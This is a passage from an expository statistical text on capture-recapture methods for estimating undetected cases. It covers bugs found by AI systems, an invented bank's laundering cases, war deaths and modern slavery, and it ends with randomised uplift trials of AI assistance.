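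Eick and colleagues tried the method on 13 review sessions, but nobody knew how many defects the reviewed documents contained. Briand, El Emam and colleagues later used four documents in which researchers had planted 15 to 29 known defects each. They recommended a model that allows some defects to be easier to detect than others. Two lists give too few counts to estimate these differences, so the model needs more than two inspectors.

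Geer also describes a method for ponds from which the biologist removes each catch, which resembles software whose developers fix bugs as they learn of them. Suppose two hunts of equal effort each catch the same share of the animals present. The first catches *n*₁ of *N*, and the second catches *n*₂ of the remaining *N* − *n*₁. Setting the two shares equal gives:

*N* = *n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂)

Aggarwal and Singh of HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes, apply this formula to AI in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*. In their hypothetical example, two human teams find 80 and then 60 vulnerabilities, which implies 320 in total. An AI system's two passes produce 800 and then 720 findings, which implies 8,000. They use the contrast to argue that software contains far more vulnerabilities than earlier searches suggested.

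This may be true, but invented figures can't support it, and the formula is unreliable when the second catch is nearly as large as the first. The difference of 80 findings has a standard error of about 39. If chance had made the difference 40, the estimate would have doubled to 16,000. False alarms distort the estimate even more because fixing real bugs doesn't remove them. If 500 of the findings in each pass were false alarms, the real finds would be 300 and 220, and the total would be 300² / 80 = 1,125.

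### The five assumptions

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate depends on five assumptions. The table gives the usual direction of the error when each one fails.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed population | Someone removes one system's finds before the other system looks | Too high |
| Exact matching | Two reports of the same case look different | Too high |
| | Reports of two different cases look the same | Too low |
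| No false finds | Each list contains its own false alarms | Too high |
| Independence | One system learns from the other's finds | Too low |
| | Each system avoids what the other covers | Too high |
| Equal catchability | The same cases are easy for both systems | Too low |
| | Cases that are easy for one system are hard for the other | Too high |

The population can change even if nobody acts on the finds. If new launderers replace a fifth of the old ones between two searches, the overlap falls by about a fifth and the estimate rises by a quarter. If some launderers leave and nobody replaces them, the estimate is still right for the date of the first search, provided found and unfound cases are equally likely to leave.

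A bank can easily match accounts by comparing their numbers, but bugs are harder to match. If the evaluator misses 10% of the matches, the estimated total will be 11% too high.

Biologists also encounter false finds when they identify animals from genetic samples. An error in reading the DNA can create a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again. The ghost adds to the count of marked animals but not to the overlap, so the estimate rises.

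Independence fails if the systems influence each other or share methods. The product that HSBC uses learns from the bank's past investigations, so if the old rules prompted most of those investigations, the new model will tend to find the same kinds of case, which would make the estimated total too low. The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which two programs listed the citations in mathematics textbooks, one by searching for labels and the other for names. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, partly because an author usually cites a result in one way or the other. This habit inflated the estimated total, as did false matches in the search by name.

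Equal catchability has to hold for only one of the two systems. If one system is equally likely to find each true case, its finds are a fair sample of all the cases, and the other system can favour easy cases to any degree. A random audit meets this condition by design. If the invented bank's infallible investigators opened a random 2,000 of its 100,000 accounts, they would find about 20 launderers, of whom the AI system would have flagged about 10. The estimate would be 500 × 20 / 10 = 1,000, which is correct. But with only 10 shared cases, its standard error would be nearly 190.

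### The invented bank's two lists

At the invented bank, the old rules found 230 true cases, the AI system found 500, and 169 were on both lists. An evaluator who knows only these counts would calculate:

230 × 500 / 169 = 680

The true total is 1,000. An evaluator who skipped the checking and used all the alerts would do much worse, because the rules flagged 2,300 accounts, the AI system flagged 1,250, and they shared 319:

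2,300 × 1,250 / 319 = 9,013

| | Truth | From verified finds | From unverified alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of true cases | 1,000 | 680 | 9,000 |
| 95% interval for the total | | 640 to 720 | 8,200 to 9,800 |
| AI system's sensitivity | 50% | 74% | 14% |
| Old rules' sensitivity | 23% | 34% | 26% |

Neither interval contains the true total. Both account for chance variation in the overlap but are calculated assuming that the method's five conditions hold, so a narrow interval is not evidence that those conditions are met.

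The estimate from verified finds is too low because easy cases dominate the overlap. They make up 40% of the bank's true cases but 160 of the 169 that both systems found. If every case had been equally easy to find, the overlap would have been only 0.23 × 0.50 × 1,000 = 115 cases. The extra 54 shared cases make both systems look more thorough than they are.

If investigators can sort the finds into easy and hard, they can make a separate estimate for each group:

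easy cases: 200 × 320 / 160 = 400

hard cases: 30 × 180 / 9 = 600

These estimates add up to the correct total of 1,000. But the hard group's estimate depends on nine shared cases and has a standard error of about 135. Sorting by something unrelated to difficulty, such as the first letter of the customer's name, would leave the estimated total at about 680.

The bank can still use the estimate of 680 without sorting the cases. If its staff have good reason to think that the same cases are easy for both systems, 680 is a plausible minimum for the total number of launderers. They could then conclude that there are probably at least 120 launderers beyond the 561 they have found, and that the AI system misses at least a quarter of the total.

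The estimate from unverified alerts is too high because most false alarms appear on only one list. If the systems had shared no false alarms, the estimate would have been 680 divided by the product of their precisions, or 680 / (0.10 × 0.40) = 17,000. The 150 shared false alarms reduce it to 9,000 because they inflate the overlap, which offsets part of the error from the unshared ones.

Investigators can avoid this error without checking all 3,231 flagged accounts. They can estimate the number of true cases on each list from a random sample, as long as they also sample the overlap separately. An account that both systems flag is more likely to be a true case than one that only one system flags. At this bank, 53% of the shared alerts are true cases, so applying the AI system's precision of 40% to them would underestimate the true cases in the overlap and therefore overestimate the total.

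### A test against a complete list

Takamatsu and colleagues measured the effect of false finds on a collection for which they had a nearly complete list. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof, written largely by Anthropic's Claude, fills about 175,000 files in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Volunteers began deleting definitions and theorems that no longer seemed to be used. Some deletions broke the proof because a text search had missed places where other parts relied on the deleted items.

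The researchers therefore built an index from the compiled files, in which Lean has already worked out what each name refers to. They drew 1,000 files at random and treated the index as the truth. For these files, the index listed 74,660 uses of an item from another file, counting each item once per file. They then searched the text of the same files with two simple programs and combined each program's results with the index, as if the index were another incomplete list.

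| | Simple search | More careful search |
|---|---|---|
| Uses reported | 14,704 | 38,572 |
| Confirmed by the index | 12,025 | 33,711 |
| Precision | 81.8% | 87.4% |
| Recall | 16.1% | 45.2% |
| Estimated total divided by true total | 1.22 | 1.14 |

Takamatsu and colleagues point out that the last row follows from the arithmetic. If the first list is complete, then *n*₁ is the true total, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate divided by the truth is *n*₂ / *m*, the number of reported uses divided by the number of correct ones, or 1 / precision. Recall cancels out, so a search that found less than a sixth of the uses still gave an estimate only 22% too high.

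The study therefore provides little evidence about how well the method works with two incomplete lists. When one list contains every true case, neither dependence between the lists nor differences in how hard cases are to find can affect the estimate. The study does measure the precision of reasonable text searches, and so how much error false finds alone can cause. With the simple search, the 95% interval for the total was 90,654 to 91,930, although the true total was 74,660.

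Some uses also never appear in the text, because Lean fills them in automatically. These make up an unknown share of the 40,949 uses that the more careful search missed. If both lists had come from text searches, neither could have included these uses, so the overlap would have contained no information about them. A bank has the same problem with any type of laundering that leaves no trace in the data its systems read.

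The search results also show why an evaluator should estimate easy and hard cases separately. The simple search found 97.3% of the uses within a single file but only 16.1% of those between files. The estimate for all uses together was 1.12 times the true number, compared with 1.03 times for uses within files and 1.22 times for those between files.

### Two bug finders at Google

Project Zero's comparison of BigSleep and Fuzzilli provides two real lists of vulnerabilities drawn from an unknown total. BigSleep found 45 actionable vulnerabilities in V8 and Fuzzilli found 37. Groß reports a 25% overlap in Chrome's bug tracker but warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 gave an estimated overlap of about 60%.

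The tracker misses overlap partly because developers fix bugs after one system reports them. The other system can then no longer find those bugs, even if it would have done so a day later. Sometimes the second system reports a bug before the fix, but its report closes automatically when the fix arrives and drops out of the count of actionable vulnerabilities.

Fixing vulnerabilities found by the first system before the second one searches can raise the estimate substantially. Suppose V8 contained 100 vulnerabilities and each system would independently find 60 of them, with 36 in common. If fixes removed half of the shared vulnerabilities before the second system searched, it would find only 42, and the overlap would be 18. The estimated total would be 60 × 42 / 18 = 140 instead of 100.

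For the real lists, the estimated total also depends on whether the 25% overlap is a share of all the distinct bugs found or of one system's bugs. Groß's summary describes it as an overlap "in the specific bugs reported", which could mean either. The table uses Chapman's formula and rounds the overlap to a whole number of bugs.

| Meaning of the overlap | Shared bugs | Distinct bugs found | Estimated total | Bugs neither system found |
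|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of all bugs found | 16 | 66 | 102 | 36 |
| 25% of BigSleep's bugs | 11 | 71 | 145 | 74 |
| 60% of all bugs found | 31 | 51 | 54 | 3 |

These totals are only illustrations. The last row applies an overlap measured on one set of bugs to counts from another, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. The experiments used already reported vulnerabilities, which are probably easier to find than those that remain. If so, 60% is too high for V8's vulnerabilities as a whole, and the two systems have missed more than three. The population also changed during the six months, because developers kept adding new code, and new bugs with it.

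Groß concludes, more modestly, that each system finds a substantial number of vulnerabilities that the other doesn't, so he recommends that software makers use both. This conclusion holds whether the systems shared 16 vulnerabilities or 31. Switching off Fuzzilli would have lost 21 vulnerabilities in the first case and 6 in the second.

### How much dependence would change the answer

Two lists can't show whether the systems are independent, but an evaluator can calculate the total for different degrees of dependence. Let *b* be the number of true cases that only the first system found, *c* the number that only the second found, and *h* the hidden number that neither found. The odds ratio measures how strongly the two systems' results go together:

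odds ratio = (*m* × *h*) / (*b* × *c*)

An odds ratio of 1 means that the systems are independent across all true cases. At 3, the odds that one system finds a case are three times as high if the other system finds it too. At one third, they are three times as low. Rearranging the formula gives the hidden number:

*h* = odds ratio × *b* × *c* / *m*

With 16 shared bugs in V8, BigSleep alone found 29 and Fuzzilli alone found 21. If the systems are independent, the hidden number is 29 × 21 / 16 = 38, and adding the 66 known bugs gives 104. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which Chapman's correction reduces to 102. Other odds ratios give other totals:

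| Odds ratio | V8 vulnerabilities | True cases at the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 79 | 601 |
| 1 | 104 | 680 |
| 3 | 180 | 919 |
| 5 | 256 | 1,158 |

Every row fits the observed counts equally well. For V8, the estimated total ranges from 79 to 180, which is wider than the 95% interval for sampling error alone (about 74 to 130). Finding more bugs with the same two systems would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place.

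An evaluator still has to decide which odds ratios are plausible. Even a range as wide as one third to three would have excluded the true odds ratio at the invented bank, which is (169 × 439) / (61 × 331) = 3.7. The odds ratio is exactly 1 within the easy cases and within the hard cases, so mixing the two groups is the only reason it rises to 3.7.

Planted cases can provide evidence about the odds ratio, because the evaluator knows how many of them both systems missed. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, an ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, and the competing AI systems together found 54. The fuzzer had missed 22 of those 54, so the two lists shared 32. Together they contained 56 vulnerabilities, which left seven that neither the fuzzer nor the AI systems found. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total would have been 34 × 54 / 32 ≈ 57, implying that only one had been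 missed. The odds ratio was (32 × 7) / (2 × 22) ≈ 5.1.

That figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 27, because the fuzzer found only two vulnerabilities that the AI systems missed. The competing systems also ran their own fuzzers, which probably increased the overlap. BigSleep and Fuzzilli differ more in how they work, and fixes hide some of their shared bugs, so the odds ratio in Chrome's tracker could well be lower than 5. If it is between one third and three, and 16 bugs were shared, BigSleep's sensitivity is between 25% and 57%.

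## Estimating the total from three or more systems

An evaluator cannot tell from two lists alone whether the systems that produced them are independent. A third list provides some evidence because it includes true cases that both of the other systems missed. The evaluator can use those cases to measure how strongly the two systems' results are correlated.

### Measuring dependence with a third list

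The invented bank's third list comes from its review team, which searched the accounts without seeing either system's results. If investigators checked every account flagged by the rules, the AI system or the team, and made no mistakes, they would confirm 665 true cases on average. The table sorts these cases by who found them, and its counts include fractions because they are averages.

| | Team found | Team missed |
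|---|---|---|
| Rules and AI found | 97.8 | 71.2 |
| Only the rules found | 28.2 | 32.8 |
| Only the AI found | 130.2 | 200.8 |
| Neither found | 103.8 | unknown |

All four counts are known for the cases the team found. Among those cases, the odds ratio between the rules and the AI system is:

(97.8 × 103.8) / (28.2 × 130.2) = 2.765

If the odds ratio is the same among the cases the team missed, the unknown count is:

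2.765 × 32.8 × 200.8 / 71.2 = 256

Adding the 665 known cases gives a total of 921, which is much closer to the true 1,000 than the 680 the bank calculated from two lists.

The estimate is still too low because the odds ratio is actually 3.62 among the cases the team missed. The rules and the AI system appear dependent only because some cases are easy and others hard, and that mix differs between the cases the team found and those it missed. The team found 240 easy cases and 120 hard ones, and it missed 160 easy cases and 480 hard ones.

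The 95% interval, about 800 to 1,155, contains the true total, but more data would not remove the error. At a bank with ten times as many accounts and the same detection rates, the interval would be about 8,700 to 9,800, which excludes the true total of 10,000.

The bank must also remove false alarms before making this estimate. If it applied the same calculation to the three systems' unchecked alerts, it would estimate about 120,000 launderers, which is more than its number of accounts.

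### Log-linear models

Statisticians usually do this calculation with a log-linear model, which expresses the logarithm of each expected count as a sum. With three lists, the full model is:

log(expected count) = *u* + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃ + *u*₁₂ + *u*₁₃ + *u*₂₃ + *u*₁₂₃

Each numbered term applies only to cases on every list in its subscript. The terms *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ allow the lists to differ in length, and *u*₁₂, *u*₁₃ and *u*₂₃ allow each pair of lists to be dependent. Only *u* applies to cases on no list, so it determines the hidden number.

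The model has eight terms, but three lists provide only seven counts, so the analyst has to fix at least one term. The usual choice is to set *u*₁₂₃, the three-way interaction, to zero. This means that the odds ratio between any two lists is the same whether or not a case is on the third, as in the bank's calculation. The hidden number is then:

*n*₀₀₀ = *n*₁₁₁*n*₁₀₀*n*₀₁₀*n*₀₀₁ / (*n*₁₁₀*n*₁₀₁*n*₀₁₁)

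Here *n*₁₁₀ is the number of cases on the first two lists but not the third, and so on.

The seven counts can't show whether the three-way interaction is really zero, because the model can reproduce them exactly with any other value. The table shows the bank's total for several values:

| Odds ratio among cases the team missed, divided by odds ratio among cases it found | Estimated total |
|---|---|
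| 0.5 | 793 |
| 1 (no three-way interaction) | 921 |
| 1.31 (the true value) | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,176 |
| 3 | 1,432 |

With four lists, an analyst can estimate three-way interactions but must make an assumption about the four-way one. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield point out in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) that such assumptions become harder to judge as lists are added. People can reason about an odds ratio, but the four-way interaction is a ratio of ratios of odds ratios, which few people have any intuition about.

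Analysts often drop pair terms that the data don't clearly support, because a simpler model gives a narrower interval, but that interval can miss the true total. At the bank, the AI system and the team are dependent, but a significance test on the average counts would not detect it (*p* = 0.12). An analyst who dropped the term for that pair would estimate 825 cases, with an interval of about 780 to 890, which excludes the true total that the full model's interval contains. Dropping all three pair terms would lower the estimate to about 760.

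Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues therefore recommend keeping all the terms that the data can estimate, even though the interval is wider.

### Chao's lower bound

In 1987 Anne Chao published a simpler method that aims only for a minimum. It uses the number of cases that exactly one detector found, *f*₁, and the number that exactly two found, *f*₂. With *t* detectors, the minimum hidden number is:

[(*t* − 1) / *t*] × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

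With three detectors, this simplifies to *f*₁² / (3*f*₂). To see why it works, suppose there are *N* true cases and each detector independently has the same chance *p* of finding each one. The expected counts are:

- no detector: *N*(1 − *p*)³
- exactly one: 3*Np*(1 − *p*)²
- exactly two: 3*Np*²(1 − *p*)

Squaring the second expression and dividing by three times the third gives the first, so the formula recovers the hidden number exactly. If some cases are easier to find than others, the true hidden number is higher than the formula's result, so the result is a minimum.

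At the bank, exactly one detector found 337.4 of the cases, and exactly two found 229.6. The minimum number of hidden cases is 337.4² / (3 × 229.6) = 165, for a total of 830. Analysts with many detectors often leave out the factor (*t* − 1) / *t* because it is close to 1, but with three detectors it is 2/3, and leaving it out would raise the bank's total to 913.

Despite its name, the "lower bound" can exceed the true total if the detectors are not equally good. If the bank's three detectors had the same overall sensitivities as before (23%, 50% and 36%) but all cases were equally easy to find, the formula would give 1,030. With the real mix of easy and hard cases, the differences between cases matter more than those between detectors, so the bound holds. False alarms can also push the result above the true total, since most of them add to *f*₁.

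### Three AI models and 121 possible flaws

In November 2026 the security company Echo announced that three AI models had searched the same code from three popular open-source projects for vulnerabilities, with almost no overlap in their findings. The models were Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) and GLM-5.3 (Z.ai). IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026) reproduces the company's press release.

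The three models produced 446 raw findings. Echo then removed repeated reports, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that an attacker could not reach (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). This left 121 distinct potential issues, of which 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two and 1 by all three.

Chao's formula gives 100² / (3 × 20) ≈ 167 hidden issues and a total of about 288. The models found an average of 48 issues each, about a sixth of the estimated total.

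The small overlap may therefore be less surprising than it sounds. If there were 288 issues and each model independently had a one-in-six chance of finding each one, we would expect about 100 issues to be found by only one model, 20 by exactly two and 1.3 by all three. Echo reported almost exactly these counts. The models could be looking for the same kinds of flaw and each missing most of them.

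Echo researcher Yuval Saggie argues that a second model will very likely find bugs the first one missed, but a second run of the same model might also find new bugs. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that each model searched each project only once. Running every model twice would show whether bug lists from two different models overlap less than lists from two runs of the same model.

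The estimate of 288 also depends on whether the 121 issues are real. The models rated 55 of them high or critical, and Echo tested whether an attacker could exploit each of those. Smith reports that 31 were as serious as claimed, 11 were real but less harmful, and 13 (24%) did not work. GLM-5.3, one of the three models being tested, wrote the code for these checks.

False findings would mostly add to the 100 findings that only one model reported. Failing to match two models' descriptions of the same bug would also add to them, because the bug would be counted as two separate findings. The next table shows how much such errors would affect the estimate.

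| Assumption | One model | Two models | Three models | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo's counts are correct | 100 | 20 | 1 | 288 |
| 10 single finds are really 5 shared bugs | 90 | 25 | 1 | 224 |
| 24 single finds are false | 76 | 20 | 1 | 193 |
| 40 single finds are false | 60 | 20 | 1 | 141 |

If 40 of the 100 issues found by only one system are false, the estimated total falls by half. Even if all 121 issues are real and correctly matched, sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 210 to 420.

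Agreement between the models did not guarantee that a finding was worth reporting. All three models flagged the same eight raw findings, but only one survived Echo's filtering. Some of the other seven may have been repeats.

The press release doesn't give the number of shared findings for each pair of models, which the log-linear formula requires. Even with those numbers, the estimate would be very unstable. If the shared findings were spread about evenly across the pairs and one was common to all three models, the estimate would be 247 issues in total. With two common to all three it would be 374, and with none it would be 120, meaning that no issues remained hidden. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (Chan, Silverman and Vincent, 2019) develops procedures for lists that barely overlap, including checks on whether the usual estimate exists.

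Echo has a commercial interest in the finding that one model is not enough, because it sells software it has hardened against attack and a product that runs several AI models to look for vulnerabilities.

### Why a good fit doesn't settle the total

Echo's counts are also compatible with a much higher total. Suppose the three projects contain 475 bugs, and each model has a 5% chance of finding each of 351 hard ones and a 25% chance of finding each of the other 124. The expected numbers of bugs found by exactly one, exactly two and all three models would then be 100, 20 and 2. With 288 equally difficult bugs, they would be 100, 20 and 1.3. Echo has only one bug that all three models found, which isn't enough to distinguish between the two totals.

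Statisticians call this an identification problem. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues separate an estimate into two parts. The first describes how the known cases are divided among the lists, which an analyst can check against the data. The second links that pattern to the share of cases on no list, and an analyst cannot check this link with any amount of data from the same lists. The researchers use Link's 2003 definition, under which a model identifies the total only if the pattern among known cases determines the share on no list.

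Two models can therefore fit the known cases equally well and give very different totals. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show this with four lists of civilians killed in the 1999 Kosovo war, which together contain 4,400 deaths:

| Assumption | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the lists are independent | 9,691 | 8,074 to 11,308 |
| No four-way interaction | 16,941 | 5,304 to 28,579 |

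The lower estimate is the ordinary two-list estimate, applied to interviews by the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch. Their lists contained 1,528 and 685 deaths, with 108 in common, which gives 1,528 × 685 / 108 = 9,691. The researchers prefer this estimate because they can defend its assumption. The two organisations interviewed refugees in similar places, and neither tried to include or exclude the other's witnesses.

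They also acknowledge that Human Rights Watch chose where to work partly based on reports of abuses, so deaths on its list may have been more likely to appear on the other list too. An odds ratio of about 1.4 between the lists would raise the estimate to 12,942.

With more lists, a model can account for some differences in difficulty directly by dividing cases into classes, such as easy and hard, and treating the detectors as independent within each class. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that such a model identifies the total only if there are at least twice as many lists as classes. The bank's cases fall into two classes, so it would need a fourth detector. Even then, the bank would have to know that there were only two classes and that all four detectors were independent within each.

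*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) proposes another assumption for data with many lists, partly because existing assumptions can be hard to understand and justify. However, *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) reports that a wrong assumption strongly affected every estimator it tested, including its own.

Evaluators who can't defend any assumption have two reasonable options. One is to publish no estimate, as Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) suggests the other, which is to estimate only the number of cases whose chance of being found exceeds some threshold. For software, this could be the number of bugs that a search of this kind has a realistic chance of finding. This estimate would leave out the hardest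 bugs, but it would be more reliable than an estimate of the total.

### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

The same methods have influenced government policy. In 2015 Bales, Hesketh and Silverman estimated that the UK had 11,313 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013, with a 95% interval of 9,889 to 13,063. Their method, called multiple-systems estimation, used five lists (from the police, local authorities, other government bodies, charities and the public) that together contained 2,744 people. In 2018 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, still described a range of 10,000 to 13,000 as "the most robust estimate to date".

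Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, argue that nobody should rely on this figure. They reanalysed the same five lists with different models:

| Terms in the model | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six of the ten pair terms, chosen by significance tests (the original model) | 11,313 | 9,889 to 13,063 |
| All ten pair terms | 11,233 | 6,155 to 20,761 |
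| Pair and three-way terms, chosen by removing the least useful | 5,552 | 4,407 to 7,485 |

One criticism of the original model's narrow interval is that Bales and colleagues used the data to choose which pair terms to include, then calculated the interval as if they had chosen the terms in advance. Whitehead and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets, each with 8,432 hidden victims. The original selection method gave an average estimate of 12,193, and only 39.1% of its 95% intervals contained the true number. With all ten pair terms included, 94.4% did.

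Whitehead and colleagues also object that the original model assumes no three-way interactions. The data are too sparse to test this assumption, but allowing for such interactions can halve the estimate. In another simulation, where the interactions existed but the model left them out, almost none of the intervals contained the true number.

The method's defenders replied in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020). They note that the critics accept that any estimate requires some assumption, and argue that researchers should explore a wider range of capture-recapture models. According to the critics' rejoinder, *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020), the defenders also stress the value of having an estimate in richer countries, where no reliable one existed before.

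Some evidence suggests that the estimates are stable. Bales and colleagues tried five other combinations of lists, and all gave totals between 10,900 and 11,500. Silverman later used a Bayesian method that gave 11,100 when it included all the pair terms, although the interval ran from 5,900 to 22,200. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2021) compared several methods on data about modern slavery and found general agreement among them.

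But agreement between methods is weak evidence if they share an assumption. All the UK analyses that gave about 11,000 assume there are no three-way interactions. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* also explains that when lists barely overlap, the methods tend to treat them as independent. In data from New Orleans, only 12 people were on more than one list, so there was little evidence of how the lists were related.

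The critics are right that the interval is too narrow. The comparison of methods likewise concludes that some published intervals were very narrow because they ignored uncertainty about which model to use. But the critics' figure of 5,552 is no more trustworthy than the original, because they also used the data to choose their model's terms. It shows that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of model, but not that the true number is lower. A range of about 6,000 to 21,000 would be more defensible than 10,000 to 13,000, though even that assumes there are no three-way interactions.

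Whitehead and colleagues suggest tracking the number of known victims over time instead of estimating the hidden number. This works only if the share of victims that agencies detect stays roughly constant, or if researchers can correct for changes in it. It would not help evaluate a new AI detector, because the evaluator wants to measure how the detector changes that share.

### Tests on incomplete logs

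A few researchers have begun to apply capture-recapture to AI systems' outputs and records. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) briefly describes two such projects. Hirashima's VSAT estimates how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is. The model examines the application from several angles, and the findings from each angle form one list. Kansal used several language models as judges to estimate the number of wrong labels in a dataset. The intervals were valid but so wide that they were no more useful than a count of the errors found.

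Theodoro's own study estimates how many actions by AI agents are missing from a set of incomplete logs. It is more informative because the true total was known from a separate, complete record that the estimation method did not use.

In the main test, each run contained 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were in none of the three logs. Two of the logs were similar and tended to miss the same actions, so Theodoro combined them into one list. The estimate came from a log-linear model with one pair term, based on the overlap between this list and the third log, which was of a different kind.

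The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 (97%) of the 277 runs that Theodoro analysed. The median error was about four actions. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 for technical faults, under rules fixed before the analysis. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate is 90%, with an interval of 86% to 93%. Theodoro aimed to show a rate of at least 90%, so the result is inconclusive on this stricter count because the interval extends below that target.

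The third log was essential. When Theodoro used only the two similar logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, because the two logs agreed so well that they appeared nearly complete.

Other tests, in which Theodoro simulated the missing records, show how the method fails:

| Test | Share of intervals containing the true number |
|---|---|
| Exact matching between logs | 95% |
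| Inexact matching on the same data | 40% |
| Loss that depended on the item | 19% |

In the inexact matching test, Theodoro matched records by what they described instead of by a unique number, so different actions with the same effect could look like one action. Bug reports from AI systems have a similar weakness because they rarely come with a shared identifier.

In the last test, the actions that the third log could not show were also 20% more likely to be missing from the other logs, much as every detector tends to miss the bank's hard cases. The intervals were barely wider than before, so an analyst who saw only the results would have had no reason to doubt them. When these actions were 80% more likely to be missing, the intervals again contained the true number 91% of the time, but only because their average width had grown from 39 actions to 1,903.

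Theodoro also tried an interval that allowed for some dependence between the combined list and the third log, with any odds ratio from 1 to 1.5. It contained the true number in 271 of the 277 main runs and was only about a quarter wider than the original. Theodoro chose the range of odds ratios after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

The main test used a single set-up, and its runs reused many of the same recorded sessions, so the 97% figure may not apply elsewhere. In most runs, the combined list and the third log happened to be close to independent. The median odds ratio that would have made the estimate exactly right was 1.04, compared with 3.7 for the two systems at the invented bank. An evaluator who wants similar results needs a list from a very different source, such as a random audit, and can't tell from the estimate whether the lists miss the same items.

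## Uplift measures, randomised trials and follow-up

Estimating the total number of true cases from overlapping lists always requires an assumption about how the lists are related. Many claims about AI systems are instead about uplift, the change in performance that comes from access to an AI system. A randomised trial can measure uplift without such an assumption, because people are assigned at random to work with or without the system. But when performance means the number of cases found, the trial doesn't show how many cases each group missed. Researchers in Sweden addressed this in a trial of breast cancer screening by waiting to see which cancers appeared later.

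### What uplift compares

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), AI evaluators mostly use "uplift" to mean a change in human capability or performance caused by access to AI, but organisations differ on the details. RAND, a research institute, has used the word for any increase in human performance. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has used it for studies of how people might use AI to cause harm, and OpenAI has used it for changes in performance between versions of a model.

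The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label because it implies improvement, whereas AI access can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. Whatever the label, they ask researchers to define what they will estimate before they collect any data. A complete definition includes:

- the population, meaning the people or items the result applies to
- the treatment, including which AI system people can use and how
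- the comparator, meaning what the other group works with instead
- the outcome, and how the researchers will measure it.

Measured uplift can depend heavily on the comparator. For example, a radiologist who uses AI will probably show less uplift when compared with two unaided radiologists than with one. The meaning of "baseline" also matters, since it can be either a separate control group or the same people's performance before they had the AI system. According to the guidelines, an earlier measurement can't replace a randomised control group. HSBC's comparison of the 12 months before and after launch has this weakness.

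Researchers must also decide whether the treatment is access to the AI system or use of it. They usually compare everyone assigned to the AI group, including people who hardly used the system, with everyone assigned to the control group. This measures the effect of an organisation offering the system to its staff. Comparing only the keen users with the control group would be less reliable, because keen users may have been better at the task anyway.

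Uplift can be a difference or a ratio, and the two can rank the same results differently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews two randomised trials of AI that helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In one trial, doctors found an adenoma in 40.4% of patients without AI and 54.8% with it. In the other, they found one in 20.3% without AI and 29.1% with it. The difference is larger in the first trial (14.4 percentage points against 8.8), but the ratio is larger in the second (1.43 against 1.36). Publishing the rates for both groups lets readers calculate either measure.

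### Two trials with checkable success

Uplift is easiest to measure when researchers set the task and can check whether each person completed it. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, write that the notion of uplift "is not well defined". They recommend outcomes that depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement, and tasks that very few people can complete without AI. In their pilot study, three of the five people without AI succeeded within two attempts, with some help from an expert, which left little room for AI to improve the result. Four of the five with AI succeeded.

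Two larger trials followed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for the AI Security Institute. All 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges arranged in three chains, and half of them had AI tools. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a whole chain. With AI, the completion rate on the easiest chain was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among participants with technical experience. Most estimates across the three chains were not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI.

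Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, although this result was not significant either. Even in a randomised trial, such comparisons can mislead because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helps some weaker participants finish, the finishers in the AI group will be less skilled on average than those in the control group, and the comparison will understate how much time AI saves.

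Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe a trial by the research organisation Active Site. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They worked on laboratory tasks for eight weeks, and assessors who didn't know which group a participant belonged to scored the tasks against fixed criteria. The main outcome was completion of a workflow of three core tasks:

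| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the workflow | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

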